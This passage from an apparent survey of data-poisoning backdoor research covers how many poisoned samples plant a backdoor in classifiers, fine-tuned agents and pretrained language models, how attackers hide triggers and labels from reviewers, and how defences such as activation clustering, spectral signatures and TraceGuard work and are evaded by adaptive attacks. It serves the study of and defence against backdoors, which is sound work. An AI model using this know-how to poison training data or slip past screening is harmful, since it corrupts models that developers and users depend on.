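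Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter agent 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as planted if the ASR reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. Their clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the pretraining runs, but it is good evidence that a high poisoning rate can't make up for too few poisoned samples.

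### One poisoned sample

In theory, one poisoned sample can be enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for an attacker who has seen none of the individual training samples.

The proof treats each input as a vector with one dimension per feature. The attacker picks a random direction, places one sample far out along it and gives that sample the target label. Adding a multiple of the same vector to any test input then triggers the backdoor. When there are many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all the clean samples, so they have little influence on the model's output along that direction.

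Little influence isn't none, and the poisoned sample has to outweigh all the clean ones together. For a linear classifier, the theorem requires its length s to satisfy

s > ½ (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C)).

N is the number of training samples, R is an upper limit on the length of a clean sample, and C sets how strongly the training penalises errors relative to large weights. τ is an upper limit on how closely any clean sample lines up with the chosen direction, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. When NτR is large, the condition is roughly s > NτR. The attacker needs only one sample, but its required length grows with the size of the dataset.

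For a linear classifier trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this bound is roughly 4,000 times R. Pixel values in valid images are far smaller than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attack that uses a real photograph.

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows:

- the model's architecture and the learning algorithm
- the size of the training set and the regularisation strength (C above)
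- limits on the length of the inputs and on the model's outputs
- for neural networks, how fast the output can change near the poisoned sample

For linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the finished model. The results for neural networks cover plain ReLU networks with very wide layers and no bias terms (constants added at each layer). ReLU networks replace negative values in each layer's output with zero. The proof doesn't extend to the transformers behind current language models.

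In tests on seven fairly small datasets, poisoned samples much shorter than the theorem requires were enough. In the classification tasks, a single poisoned sample made the model assign the attacker's label to every triggered test input. On CIFAR-10, with the task reduced to telling vehicles from animals, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger added at test time was about four times that length.

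Peinemann and colleagues say they don't study whether anyone could detect the sample. A random audit of 300 out of 50,000 images would have only a 0.6% chance of finding it, but a program that checks every image doesn't depend on chance. Even at a normal length, a vector in a random direction would also probably look like noise rather than a vehicle or an animal. The theorem therefore supports the costless goal for an attacker who knows all this about the training, but it doesn't establish whether the attack meets the poisonless goal.

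### When the rate matters and when the number does

A 2026 result seems to contradict the idea that tiny poisoning rates are enough. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that answers questions about images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, three triggers had attack success rates of 100%, 88% and 57%, but at 0.1% all three fell to zero. They concluded that the backdoor doesn't form at 0.1% and that no defence is necessary.

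Their fine-tuning set had 3,000 samples. A rate of 1% is therefore 30 poisoned samples, and 0.1% is three. Three samples would be very few in any of the experiments above except the one-poison tests. With the same 0.1% rate, a set of 300,000 samples would contain 300 poisoned ones, and it would be reckless to leave that model undefended on the strength of this result. (The measurements are also somewhat noisy. One trigger did worse with 300 poisoned samples than with 30.)

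Comparing the experiments makes the problem with rates obvious:

| Training | Poisoned samples | Poisoning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on images and questions | 3 | 0.1% | ASR of 0% with all three triggers |
| Fine-tuning on images and questions | 30 | 1% | ASR of 57% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10 from scratch, patch trigger | 54 | 0.108% | ASR of 2% |
| CIFAR-10 from scratch, patch trigger | 108 | 0.216% | ASR of 63% |
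| Fine-tuning an agent | fewer than 750 | up to 49% | ASR never reached 90% |
| Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model | 100 | 0.00006% | failed |
| Pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | 0.00016% | succeeded |

For a given task and training procedure, the number of poisoned samples is a better guide to whether a backdoor forms than the percentage of the data that is poisoned. One attack failed with 49% of the data poisoned, while another succeeded with 0.00016%. The number of poisoned samples needed also varies, because the models, triggers and behaviours differ, but only from about 30 to about 1,000, a factor of about 30. The poisoning rates of successful attacks differ by a factor of thousands.

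Many results are reported only as poisoning rates. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, the image triggers that did poorly at 1% all had a high ASR at about 5%. The number of poisoned samples also rises fivefold, so another dataset wouldn't necessarily need 5%. Class balance can also matter. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, got an ASR above 95% at a rate of only 0.3% when some classes had far fewer samples than others.

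The rate does matter for the two things an attacker wants to avoid, discovery and damage to ordinary performance. The chance that an audit of fixed size finds poison depends on the rate, as the formula shows. So does the damage, according to Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text. It followed a power law,

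Δ ≈ K rᵃ,

where r is the poisoning rate, and K and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the model's best parameters shifted smoothly as the rate rose, a would generally be 2. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and most of the paper tries to explain why. For an attacker, the useful part is that the damage shrinks towards zero with the rate. Halder and colleagues didn't measure whether any trigger worked, so their law doesn't conflict with a constant number of documents being enough to plant one.

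The ratio of poisoned to clean data can also affect whether the backdoor stays hidden once the model is in use. Among the agents that Pallakonda and colleagues successfully backdoored, 31 of the 36 trained on no more poisoned examples than clean ones misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. Without enough clean examples, the model learns the bad behaviour but not to wait for the trigger. This limits an attacker who fine-tunes on a small dataset, but not one whose poison makes up a millionth of a web corpus.

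These results make large datasets attractive targets. The attacker needs about as many poisoned documents for a large dataset as for a smaller one, and each clean document that others add makes the poisoned ones harder to find by random checks and less damaging to the model's general performance.

### Is a smaller set really cheaper?

A fair criticism of early selection methods was that finding a small, effective set of poisoned samples might take more work than making a large one. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with one that trains a trial model for ten rounds of 60 epochs (passes through the training data). That adds up to 600 epochs before the attack starts, while the victim trains for only 100. Their own method needs 15 epochs, and a more recent one from Yang and colleagues uses a ready-made public model without training it on the victim's task.

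Spending even 15 epochs on selection may not be worthwhile if samples are cheap. With the patch trigger, 216 selected images worked almost as well as 432 random ones. At the LAION price of 0.15 cents each, leaving out 216 images saves about 32 cents. Stealth is a better reason to select, because halving the poison set lowers the chance that the 300-image audit finds a poisoned image from 93% to 73%, though detection is still likely.

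The objection is weaker for language models. Souly and colleagues generated their 250 poisoned documents with a simple recipe and scattered them at random, so they spent no extra effort searching for especially effective ones.

A poison set that is only just large enough is also unreliable. Near the threshold in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, four runs that differed only in random seed had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but almost identical training losses. Muhamed and colleagues also found wide differences between poison sets of equal size. Because the attacker usually gets one try and doesn't know where the threshold is, a sensible attacker would add a safety margin.

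In the illustrative corpus of 100 million documents, that margin adds little risk of discovery. Doubling the poison set from 250 documents to 500 raises the chance of discovery in a 10,000-document audit from 2.5% to 4.9%. In a dataset of 50,000 images, doubling from 108 to 216 raises it from 48% to 73% in a 300-image audit. An attacker therefore has little reason to look for the smallest set that works when targeting a web-scale corpus, and more reason when targeting a small dataset that someone audits.

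## Hiding poisoned samples from human reviewers

The audit figures so far are based on the assumption that a reviewer recognises every poisoned sample they look at. This is probably close to true for the red-square attack, because the wrong label and the square are both easy to see. To get past the reviewer, the attacker has to make the labels fit the samples and the trigger hard to see.

### Wrong labels are easy to find

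A reviewer can spot a wrong label without knowing anything about backdoors. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech".

A program can also pick out the samples most worth checking. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it on a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were dirty-label poisoned samples. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would include 0.6 on average.

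Turner and colleagues used this test as part of their case for the first clean-label backdoor attack. They call an attack label-consistent if all its poisoned samples look correctly labelled to a person. They expected filters to keep flagging poisoned samples as unusual and people to keep reviewing the flagged samples, so they wanted the reviewers to find nothing wrong.

### What correct labels cost the attacker

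When Turner and colleagues added a trigger to correctly labelled images, the attack mostly failed, because the model could classify the images without the trigger. Even with 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 images poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. About 75 poisoned images were enough when they were mislabelled.

The researchers solved this by making the poisoned images harder to classify without the trigger. One method used a generative model to shift each image slightly towards another class. The other made small pixel changes that mislead a separate classifier, and 75 correctly labelled images altered this way gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Throughout training, the model's loss on such images stayed high when the researchers removed the trigger, so the model relied on the trigger to fit them.

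Larger changes to the images made the attack more successful but the labels less believable. Turner and colleagues capped the changes at a level where they judged that every image they inspected still matched its label.

An attacker can also poison images that are already hard to classify. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, which is 500 images or a tenth of the target class. Their clean-label patch attack had an ASR of 37% with random images and 72% with images that a trial model had repeatedly learned and then forgotten. Their own selection method raised the ASR to 82%. For comparison, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, got an ASR of 100% by putting a patch and a wrong label on only 150 images.

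The comparison is rough, because the two groups may not have used the same patch. The 37% isn't very stable either, since Wu and colleagues report 20% for an unimproved patch attack in another experiment at the same poisoning rate. They found that black-and-white patches work much better than single-colour ones, which might explain the gap. But on any of these figures, an attacker who keeps the labels correct poisons more than three times as many images and gets a weaker backdoor.

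Difficult images may also be riskier to poison, because a photograph that a model keeps getting wrong may be blurred, badly cropped or ambiguous, and a reviewer might examine it more closely. Ranking images by loss would also tend to put it near the top of the list.

### Hiding the trigger

If a poisoned image's label fits, the trigger is the main thing a reviewer could still notice. Turner and colleagues faded their corner patch to between a quarter and a sixteenth of its full strength. The faded patches didn't work with 75 poisoned images but did with 300. As with the purple sunglasses, the attacker could still use the full-strength trigger at test time, which raised the ASR to nearly 100% for every class where the faint trigger's ASR was above 20%.

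Wu and colleagues hid their patch by choosing images that already looked similar to it in the place where they added it. This lowered the ASR of their strongest patch attack from 86% to 78%. They also tried a trigger that coarsens the colours of the whole image, at a poisoning rate of 2.5%. The ASR was 84% when they coarsened only the red channel, 72% for green and 69% for blue. They count only the blue version as stealthy, because people are less sensitive to changes in blue.

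Requiring an invisible trigger can lower the attack success rate (ASR) much further. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tuned six existing attacks to be invisible and tested them with correct labels on six mostly small datasets. Turner and colleagues' attack averaged an ASR of 2%, and a simple patch averaged 6%. Xiang and colleagues' own attack averaged 72%, but it works only if the attacker can supply AI-generated training images and add the trigger during generation.

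At the other extreme, Wu and colleagues report an ASR of 96% from just two correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. They added their selection method to Narcissus, an attack that optimises its trigger to resemble the target class's strongest features. Such a trigger may push even an unpoisoned model towards the target class, so the two images may not account for the whole ASR. Narcissus is also fairly conspicuous. Tajalli and colleagues found that it altered its CIFAR-10 training images more than an ordinary patch did, and altered its test images even more.

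In a wider comparison of ten attacks from five families, they rated only the clean-label family as leaving a large mark on the images. An attacker who keeps the labels correct therefore often has to alter the images more, which gives a reviewer more to notice.

Some attacks leave the trigger out of the training images. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong use real objects such as sunglasses as triggers. They alter ordinary photographs of the target person so that training on them has much the same effect on the model as training on mislabelled photographs of someone else in sunglasses. A reviewer might still notice the alterations. Dao and colleagues found that a strict limit on the change to each pixel left visible noise on faces, so they also penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

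### Changing only the labels

An attacker who works as an annotator may be able to change labels but not images. Suppose 1% of the training photographs show snow, and the annotator labels all of them "dog". The model learns to label photographs of snow "dog". The photographs are unaltered, so there is no artificial trigger to find, but the labels are still wrong. A reviewer might mistake one or two wrong labels for the careless errors that honest annotators make.

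The drop in the trained model's accuracy is harder to explain away. About 1% of ordinary test photographs will also show snow, and the model will get most of them wrong. Xu, Yang and colleagues explain in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* that the loss of clean accuracy is therefore roughly proportional to the poisoning rate. Averaged over six datasets, earlier methods had to relabel 10% of the data to reach an ASR of 51%, which lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. Most owners would notice that drop if they knew what accuracy to expect.

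Xu and colleagues trained a generative model to find a natural feature that is easy to recognise and has little to do with the class, such as a background colour. Relabelling 0.5% of the data gave an attack success rate of 92% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. Despite the paper's title, each relabelled image lowered clean accuracy by at least as much as before, and the improvement came from needing only a twentieth as many relabelled images.

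A poisoning rate of 0.5% would mean 250 wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 training set. A reviewer who checks 300 random images has about a 78% chance of drawing at least one of them.

### Scoring how natural a sample looks

Most papers don't ask people whether the poisoned samples look natural. For images, they usually compute how far each poisoned image is from its original. *DSBA* (2026), a paper on another image backdoor, defines three of the common scores:

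- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), in decibels, is based on the average squared change per pixel. Higher is better for the attacker.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure. It runs up to 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. Lower is better for the attacker.

The formula for PSNR is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

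where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared change. Attackers pay for a better score. In *IU* (2026), for example, triggers with a higher PSNR had a lower ASR.

PSNR averages the change over the whole image, so it doesn't show where the change is. Changing nine of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels by half the full brightness range gives a PSNR of 26.6 decibels. Changing every pixel by 4.7% of the range gives the same score, although the first change is a small bright square and the second is a faint film over the whole picture.

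A more basic problem is that a reviewer normally doesn't have the original image for comparison. A slightly warped photograph can differ from its original in almost every pixel and still look ordinary.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses this idea for a trigger that slightly warps the image. The attacker controls the training, so the attack falls outside the data-only threat model, but Nguyen and Tran also tested whether people could see the change. Forty people, briefed beforehand, judged 50 traffic-sign images for each of five attacks. The table shows three of their results alongside the similarity scores that Tajalli and colleagues measured for the same kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10.

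| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Altered images that people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 | 8.7% |
| Faint image blended over the picture | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 | 1.4% |
| Warping | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 | 38.6% |

All three scores rank the triggers in the same order as people did, but the gaps between triggers differ in size. LPIPS, which was designed to match human perception, is nearly the same for the patch and the warping, yet people missed the warping more than four times as often. This is only a rough check, because the datasets and trigger settings differ. Tajalli and colleagues call such scores "imperfect proxies for human perception".

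The blended trigger also suggests that researchers can misjudge how visible a trigger is to other people. Chen and colleagues published examples of their blended images and observed that the pattern was hard to see. Nguyen and Tran's participants caught almost every blended image, though the trigger may have been blended at a different strength.

For text, the usual scores measure fluency. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) uses perplexity, the number of grammar errors, and similarity in meaning to the original. Text rewritten by a chatbot had an average perplexity of 42, compared with about 150 for two older rewriting methods. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) found that inserting trigger words raises perplexity and adds grammar errors, while the better rewriting methods produce text that reads like ordinary writing. Perplexity and grammar checks don't need the original,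 so they are closer than the image scores to the position of a reviewer, who sees only the sample. But a fluent sentence can still be out of place where it appears.

### Tests with human reviewers

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) provides a good example of such a sentence. Thirty-four students each tried to pick the one text in five that contained a trigger. An inserted sentence that didn't suit the surrounding text gave itself away to 97% of them. After the researchers reworded it to fit, 44% found it, still more than the 20% expected from guessing. These percentages match 33 and 15 people out of 34, so the second could easily be off by ten points or more. When the trigger was the topic of the text, participants did worse than chance. (The texts were inputs to a finished model, but a reviewer of training data would face the same problem.)

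Xiang and colleagues also used a one-in-five choice, with 20 participants and 200 groups of images from each of three datasets. The participants knew what backdoor triggers typically look like, but they picked the wrong image 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing. This is the strongest evidence here that a trigger can be invisible to people. The result may not hold for ordinary photographs because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, generated images contain flaws that help hide a trigger.

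Studies of text and code are often smaller:

- *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) gave participants 100 code snippets, 25 of them with triggers. For an older attack, their F1 score was between 0.87 and 0.98. F1 combines the share of poisoned snippets that people find with the share of their accusations that are right, and its maximum is 1.
- *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) relied on three software engineers, and recorded how long they took as well as what they found. They couldn't distinguish its poisoned examples from normal code.
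- *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) had three annotators sort 40 poisoned texts from 160 clean ones. Their task was to say whether a machine or a person had written each text, which isn't quite the same as looking for poison.

In all of these tests where the proportion is known, at least a fifth of the samples were poisoned. Real poisoning rates are usually far lower, which makes false alarms much more important. Nguyen and Tran's participants caught 61% of the warped images but also flagged 17% of the clean images shown alongside them. At those rates, someone who audits 300 images from a dataset with 1% poison would flag about two poisoned images and 52 clean ones. They would then have to work out which were poisoned, probably by looking again at images that had already confused them.

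Real reviewers might raise fewer false alarms, because they wouldn't expect half of the images to be poisoned. They would probably also catch fewer poisoned images, because nobody would have told them about the trigger.

### When the data is too large to read

Reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million randomly chosen documents from the illustrative corpus of 100 million to have a 95% chance of encountering a poisoned one. At a minute per document, that would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

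Human review of a large dataset therefore makes sense mainly as a second step, after a program has chosen what to read. When Turner and colleagues ranked images by loss, the images selected for review were about 33 times as likely to be poisoned as random ones. If a ranking worked equally well on the illustrative corpus, a team that read the top 10,000 documents would have a little over a 50% chance of finding any poison, instead of 2.5%.

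But that ranking worked because the labels were wrong, and documents for pretraining a language model usually have no labels. Reviewers could instead rank documents by perplexity, which a program can compute for any text. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) tested this on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. A reviewer who started with the highest-perplexity sentences would have to read about 20,000 to find 80% of the poisoned ones. Many unpoisoned sentences are also strange, and a web corpus contains far more of them than a set of film reviews.

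## Hiding poisoned samples from statistical screening

Screening by loss or perplexity scores each sample separately, so it misses a poisoned sample that looks normal by itself. But poisoned samples usually have something in common, because the model has to learn the same trigger from all of them. Software can therefore compare samples and look for a group that stands out from the rest of its class. Two methods published in 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, do this, and researchers still test new attacks against both.

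Both methods compare activations, the numbers that a layer of the network outputs for a given input. Inputs that the network handles similarly have similar activations in the late layers.

### Activation clustering

A backdoored model can give the same answer for different reasons. In the running example, it labels an ordinary dog "dog" because of features such as ears and fur, but it labels a poisoned horse "dog" because it has detected a horse with a red square. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference to show up in the activations. (They are a different group from the one that attacked face recognition in 2017.) Their method works like this:

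1. The defender trains a model on the untrusted data, including any poison.
2. The defender runs every training sample through the model and records the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. The defender sorts the activations by class and handles each class separately.
4. A standard technique, independent component analysis, compresses each sample's activations to ten numbers, because distances between very long lists of numbers are not very informative.
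5. The k-means algorithm divides the class into two clusters, keeping each sample as close as possible to the average of its own cluster.
6. The defender decides whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. One clue is their relative size. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually held about 15% and 85% of it, while clean classes split more evenly, 30% to 70% at worst. Chen and colleagues had the most success with a slower test, in which the defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and then uses it to classify that cluster. If the new model classifies most of the photographs as dogs, the "dog" label is probably correct, but if it classifies most of them as horses, they have been mislabelled.

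When 10% of each class was poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with almost 100% accuracy, compared with 59% when clustering the raw pixels. The method was also almost perfectly accurate on traffic signs and film reviews.

However, poisoned samples made up between 10% and 33% of the target class in all of these experiments. In the CIFAR-10 attack that succeeded 63% of the time, the 108 mislabelled images made up only about 2% of the target class after they were added.

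A rough calculation shows why a small share is harder to find. Suppose that the clean activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction. The poisoned ones have the same spread, but their average lies a distance Δ away, and they make up a share ε of the class. Splitting off the poison lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centres by ε(1 − ε)Δ². Cutting the clean samples in half lowers it by about 0.64σ². Since k-means looks for the largest reduction, it isolates the poison only if

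ε(1 − ε)Δ² > 0.64σ².

Statistical screening can detect poisoned samples only if they lie far enough from the clean ones, at least 2.7σ away when 10% of the samples are poisoned (ε = 10%) and 5.7σ away when 2% are. Compressing the activations first changes these thresholds, but a smaller share of poisoned samples must still be farther away to be detected.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction in which the samples of a class vary unusually much. If the class has n samples with activations h₁, …, hₙ and average h̄, its covariance matrix is

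C = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ.

The diagonal entries give the variance of each activation, and the other entries show how pairs of activations vary together. The top direction v is the line along which the samples vary the most (mathematically, the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length 1). Each sample's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that line:

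τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².

The defender trains a model on all the data, computes these scores within each class, deletes the highest-scoring samples and retrains from scratch. In each class, the defender deletes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples they think possible.

The method works because a shared trigger adds variance in one particular direction. If Δ is now the vector from the poisoned average to the clean one, the covariance of the mixed class is

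C = (1 − ε)C_clean + εC_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds variance only along Δ. The added variance is ε(1 − ε)Δ², the same quantity that determines whether k-means finds the poison. If this amount is large enough, v points almost exactly along Δ.

A small example is a class of ten samples with two activations each. Eight samples are clean, with two at each corner (±1, ±1) of a square around the origin, so they vary equally in every direction. Both poisoned samples are at (3, 4). The average of all ten is (0.6, 0.8), and the covariance matrix has the rows (2.24, 1.92) and (1.92, 3.36). The direction of greatest variance is (0.6, 0.8), which points from the center of the clean samples to the poisoned ones. The variance is 4.8 along this direction and 0.8 at right angles to it.

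The table gives the resulting scores, and the scores after moving the poisoned samples closer, to (0.9, 1.2).

| Samples | Activations | Score with distant poison | Score with close poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (1, 1) | 0.16 | 1.21 |
| 2 clean | (1, −1) | 1.44 | 0.25 |
| 2 clean | (−1, 1) | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 2 clean | (−1, −1) | 5.76 | 2.89 |
| 2 poisoned | (3, 4) or (0.9, 1.2) | 16.00 | 1.44 |

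A defender who expects two poisoned samples deletes three. With the distant poison, this removes both poisoned samples and one clean one. With the close poison, it removes one poisoned sample and two clean ones, leaving the other poisoned sample in the data, even though the top direction is still exactly right.

The square in the score matters because v and −v describe the same line, and the choice between them determines whether the poisoned samples' projections are far above or far below average. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes a version that flags samples whose unsquared projection is far above average, which could miss poisoned samples far below it.

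Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all of the poisoned samples from the clean ones if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. (In the example, Δ² is 25 and the condition asks for 30.) The 500 mislabelled photographs in the running example make up 9% of the enlarged dog class, so the guarantee needs a gap of about 8σ. With 108 photographs, it needs about 17σ. A smaller poison set is therefore harder to find by this method too, as well as by a random audit.

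On CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. One pass of the method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results. In the worst run, 57 of the 250 poisoned images were left, but the ASR still fell from 74% to 2%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that 54 images with a patch almost never plant a backdoor on CIFAR-10. The defender only has to remove enough poisoned images to leave fewer than the attack needs.

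Most of the poisoned images the method missed came from weak backdoors. In the eight runs where the original ASR was above 95%, it removed every poisoned image.

Screening requires the defender to train the model twice and guess how many samples might be poisoned. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images deletes 750 images from every class, or 15% of the CIFAR-10 training set, even if none of the data is poisoned.

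### What both methods assume

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poisoned samples lie apart from clean samples of the same class inside the trained model. Khaddaj and colleagues call this assumption latent separability.

Screening by activations assumes that poisoned and clean samples produce activations that can be separated. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to prevent this, because the poisoned samples' activations would have to resemble the target class in a model that someone else designs and trains. But *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the activations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10, so the assumption can fail even without special effort by the attacker. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with a known defence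 in mind, have weakened the separation further. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the spectral signatures defence found none of the poisoned images for most of the class pairs.

### Could a poison set be undetectable in principle?

The failures of detection methods so far don't prove that any poison set is undetectable, because a better method might succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) constructs undetectable backdoors, but for an attacker who controls training. For an attacker who controls only data, the best-known argument for undetectability comes from Khaddaj and colleagues, who showed that natural features such as hats and tennis balls can work as triggers. Formally, a trigger and a pair of ears are both functions that output 1 if the input contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Telling them apart therefore requires an assumption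 about the clean data or the attack.

Classical statistics has good methods for finding corrupted data, but they rely on knowing how the clean data is distributed, for example that it follows a bell curve, and nobody has such a description for photographs.

Besides latent separability, Khaddaj and colleagues identify three assumptions behind existing defences, each with its own way of failing:

- The trigger is small or has a simple shape. A hat breaks this assumption.
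- Poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean inputs. Well-made clean-label samples do help.
- Every feature the model needs appears in more samples than the attacker can alter. Real datasets contain many rare features that matter.

This argument relies on examples and is not a formal proof. It rules out a detector that works without assumptions, but it doesn't show that any particular poison set would get past every reasonable assumption at once. A defender may also have information from outside the samples. If all of the cats in hats came from one new contributor, that would be suspicious whatever the photographs looked like.

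Khaddaj and colleagues went on to propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on samples with a certain feature, when exactly k training samples contain that feature. The strength of the feature is how much one more such sample adds:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

A working backdoor must be strong at some point, because g starts low without poison and ends high. If a natural feature were even stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to ignore it.

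The table shows accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images after each defence. Higher is better for the defender, and an unpoisoned model would score about 86%.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 85% |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 13% | 13% | 14% | 83% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 84% |
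| Clean-label, 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 85% |

Khaddaj and colleagues' weak results for spectral signatures against dirty-label attacks are hard to reconcile with those of Tran and colleagues, who removed similar attacks almost completely. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and used a different network. They were also comparing it with a rival method they had developed, so their results deserve some caution. Even so, results that vary this much between laboratories make the defence unreliable.

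The strongest-feature method also requires far more computation than most defenders have, because it estimates strength by training 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset. It nearly failed in one setting with a poisoning rate of 5%. Half the dataset still contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength dropped to about zero. The researchers had to train on smaller subsets to find the trigger.

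### Looking for what the attack needs

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, also base their defence on something the attack needs. They argue that an attacker can make each sample look ordinary, but the samples together must still change what the model learns.

Their argument starts with a number J that measures how strongly the trained model shows the planted behaviour. The attack succeeds if the poison raises J by at least κ. They divide the increase into contributions from patterns that poisoned samples share, such as a trigger or a repeated false association:

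ΔJ = ρ + r Σ I(z).

Here r is the poisoning rate and I(z) is the combined influence of the samples with pattern z, which depends on how common the pattern is among the poisoned samples and how much those samples push the model towards the target. The remainder ρ covers everything that the approximation misses. If ρ is too small to make the attack succeed by itself, and there are m patterns, at least one pattern must satisfy

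I(z) ≥ (κ − |ρ|) / (r m).

The smaller the poisoning rate, the more influence the strongest pattern needs. With ten times less poison, the bound is ten times higher.

However, the defender can't observe I(z), because computing it requires knowing which samples are poisoned. TraceGuard instead looks for likely side effects in datasets of images paired with text. For example, if an attacker attaches the same phrase to many different images, those samples will have similar text but dissimilar images. The method computes six such measures with ready-made public models, ranks the samples by each, and removes those near the top of several rankings. The defender doesn't need to train the victim's model or know the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues call it an empirical prediction that the side effects will be visible, which the inequality doesn't guarantee.

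They tested the prediction by varying the strength of five attacks while keeping the amount of poison fixed. As the attacks got stronger, the poisoned samples moved further from the clean ones on these measures. The similarity between each image and its own text, a common quality check, revealed almost nothing.

Across 19 attack set-ups, the TraceGuard filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best of the other filters in the comparison removed 47% of the poisoned samples and 23% of the clean ones. Training on the data TraceGuard kept resulted in an attack success measure of at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups.

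Removing most of the poisoned samples doesn't always stop an attack. In one setup, TraceGuard removed 91% of them, yet the attack succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as before. TraceGuard also missed the poison in another attack at every poisoning rate tested below 5%, the range most outside attackers use.

The tests also included attackers with full knowledge of TraceGuard. One adapted attack got 99% of its poison past the filter, but its attack success rate (ASR) without any defence fell from 87% to 8%. This fits the theory, since the attacker had to reduce the poison's influence to hide it. TraceGuard found only 13% of the poison from another adapted attack, whose ASR after filtering rose from under 2% to 16%.

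TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the samples from unpoisoned single-source datasets, and 20% from an unpoisoned mixed-source one. Samples that share a natural pattern also influence training together, so the argument that triggers are just features applies here too. TraceGuard's assumption is better than latent separability, but the method still can't distinguish planted patterns from natural ones.

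### Trading damage for stealth

*TraceGuard*'s adaptive attackers lost effect by hiding. The 2026 study of regression, *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, lets the attacker choose how much to lose. Its attacker picks poisoned points that maximise

α × (damage) − (1 − α) × (detectability),

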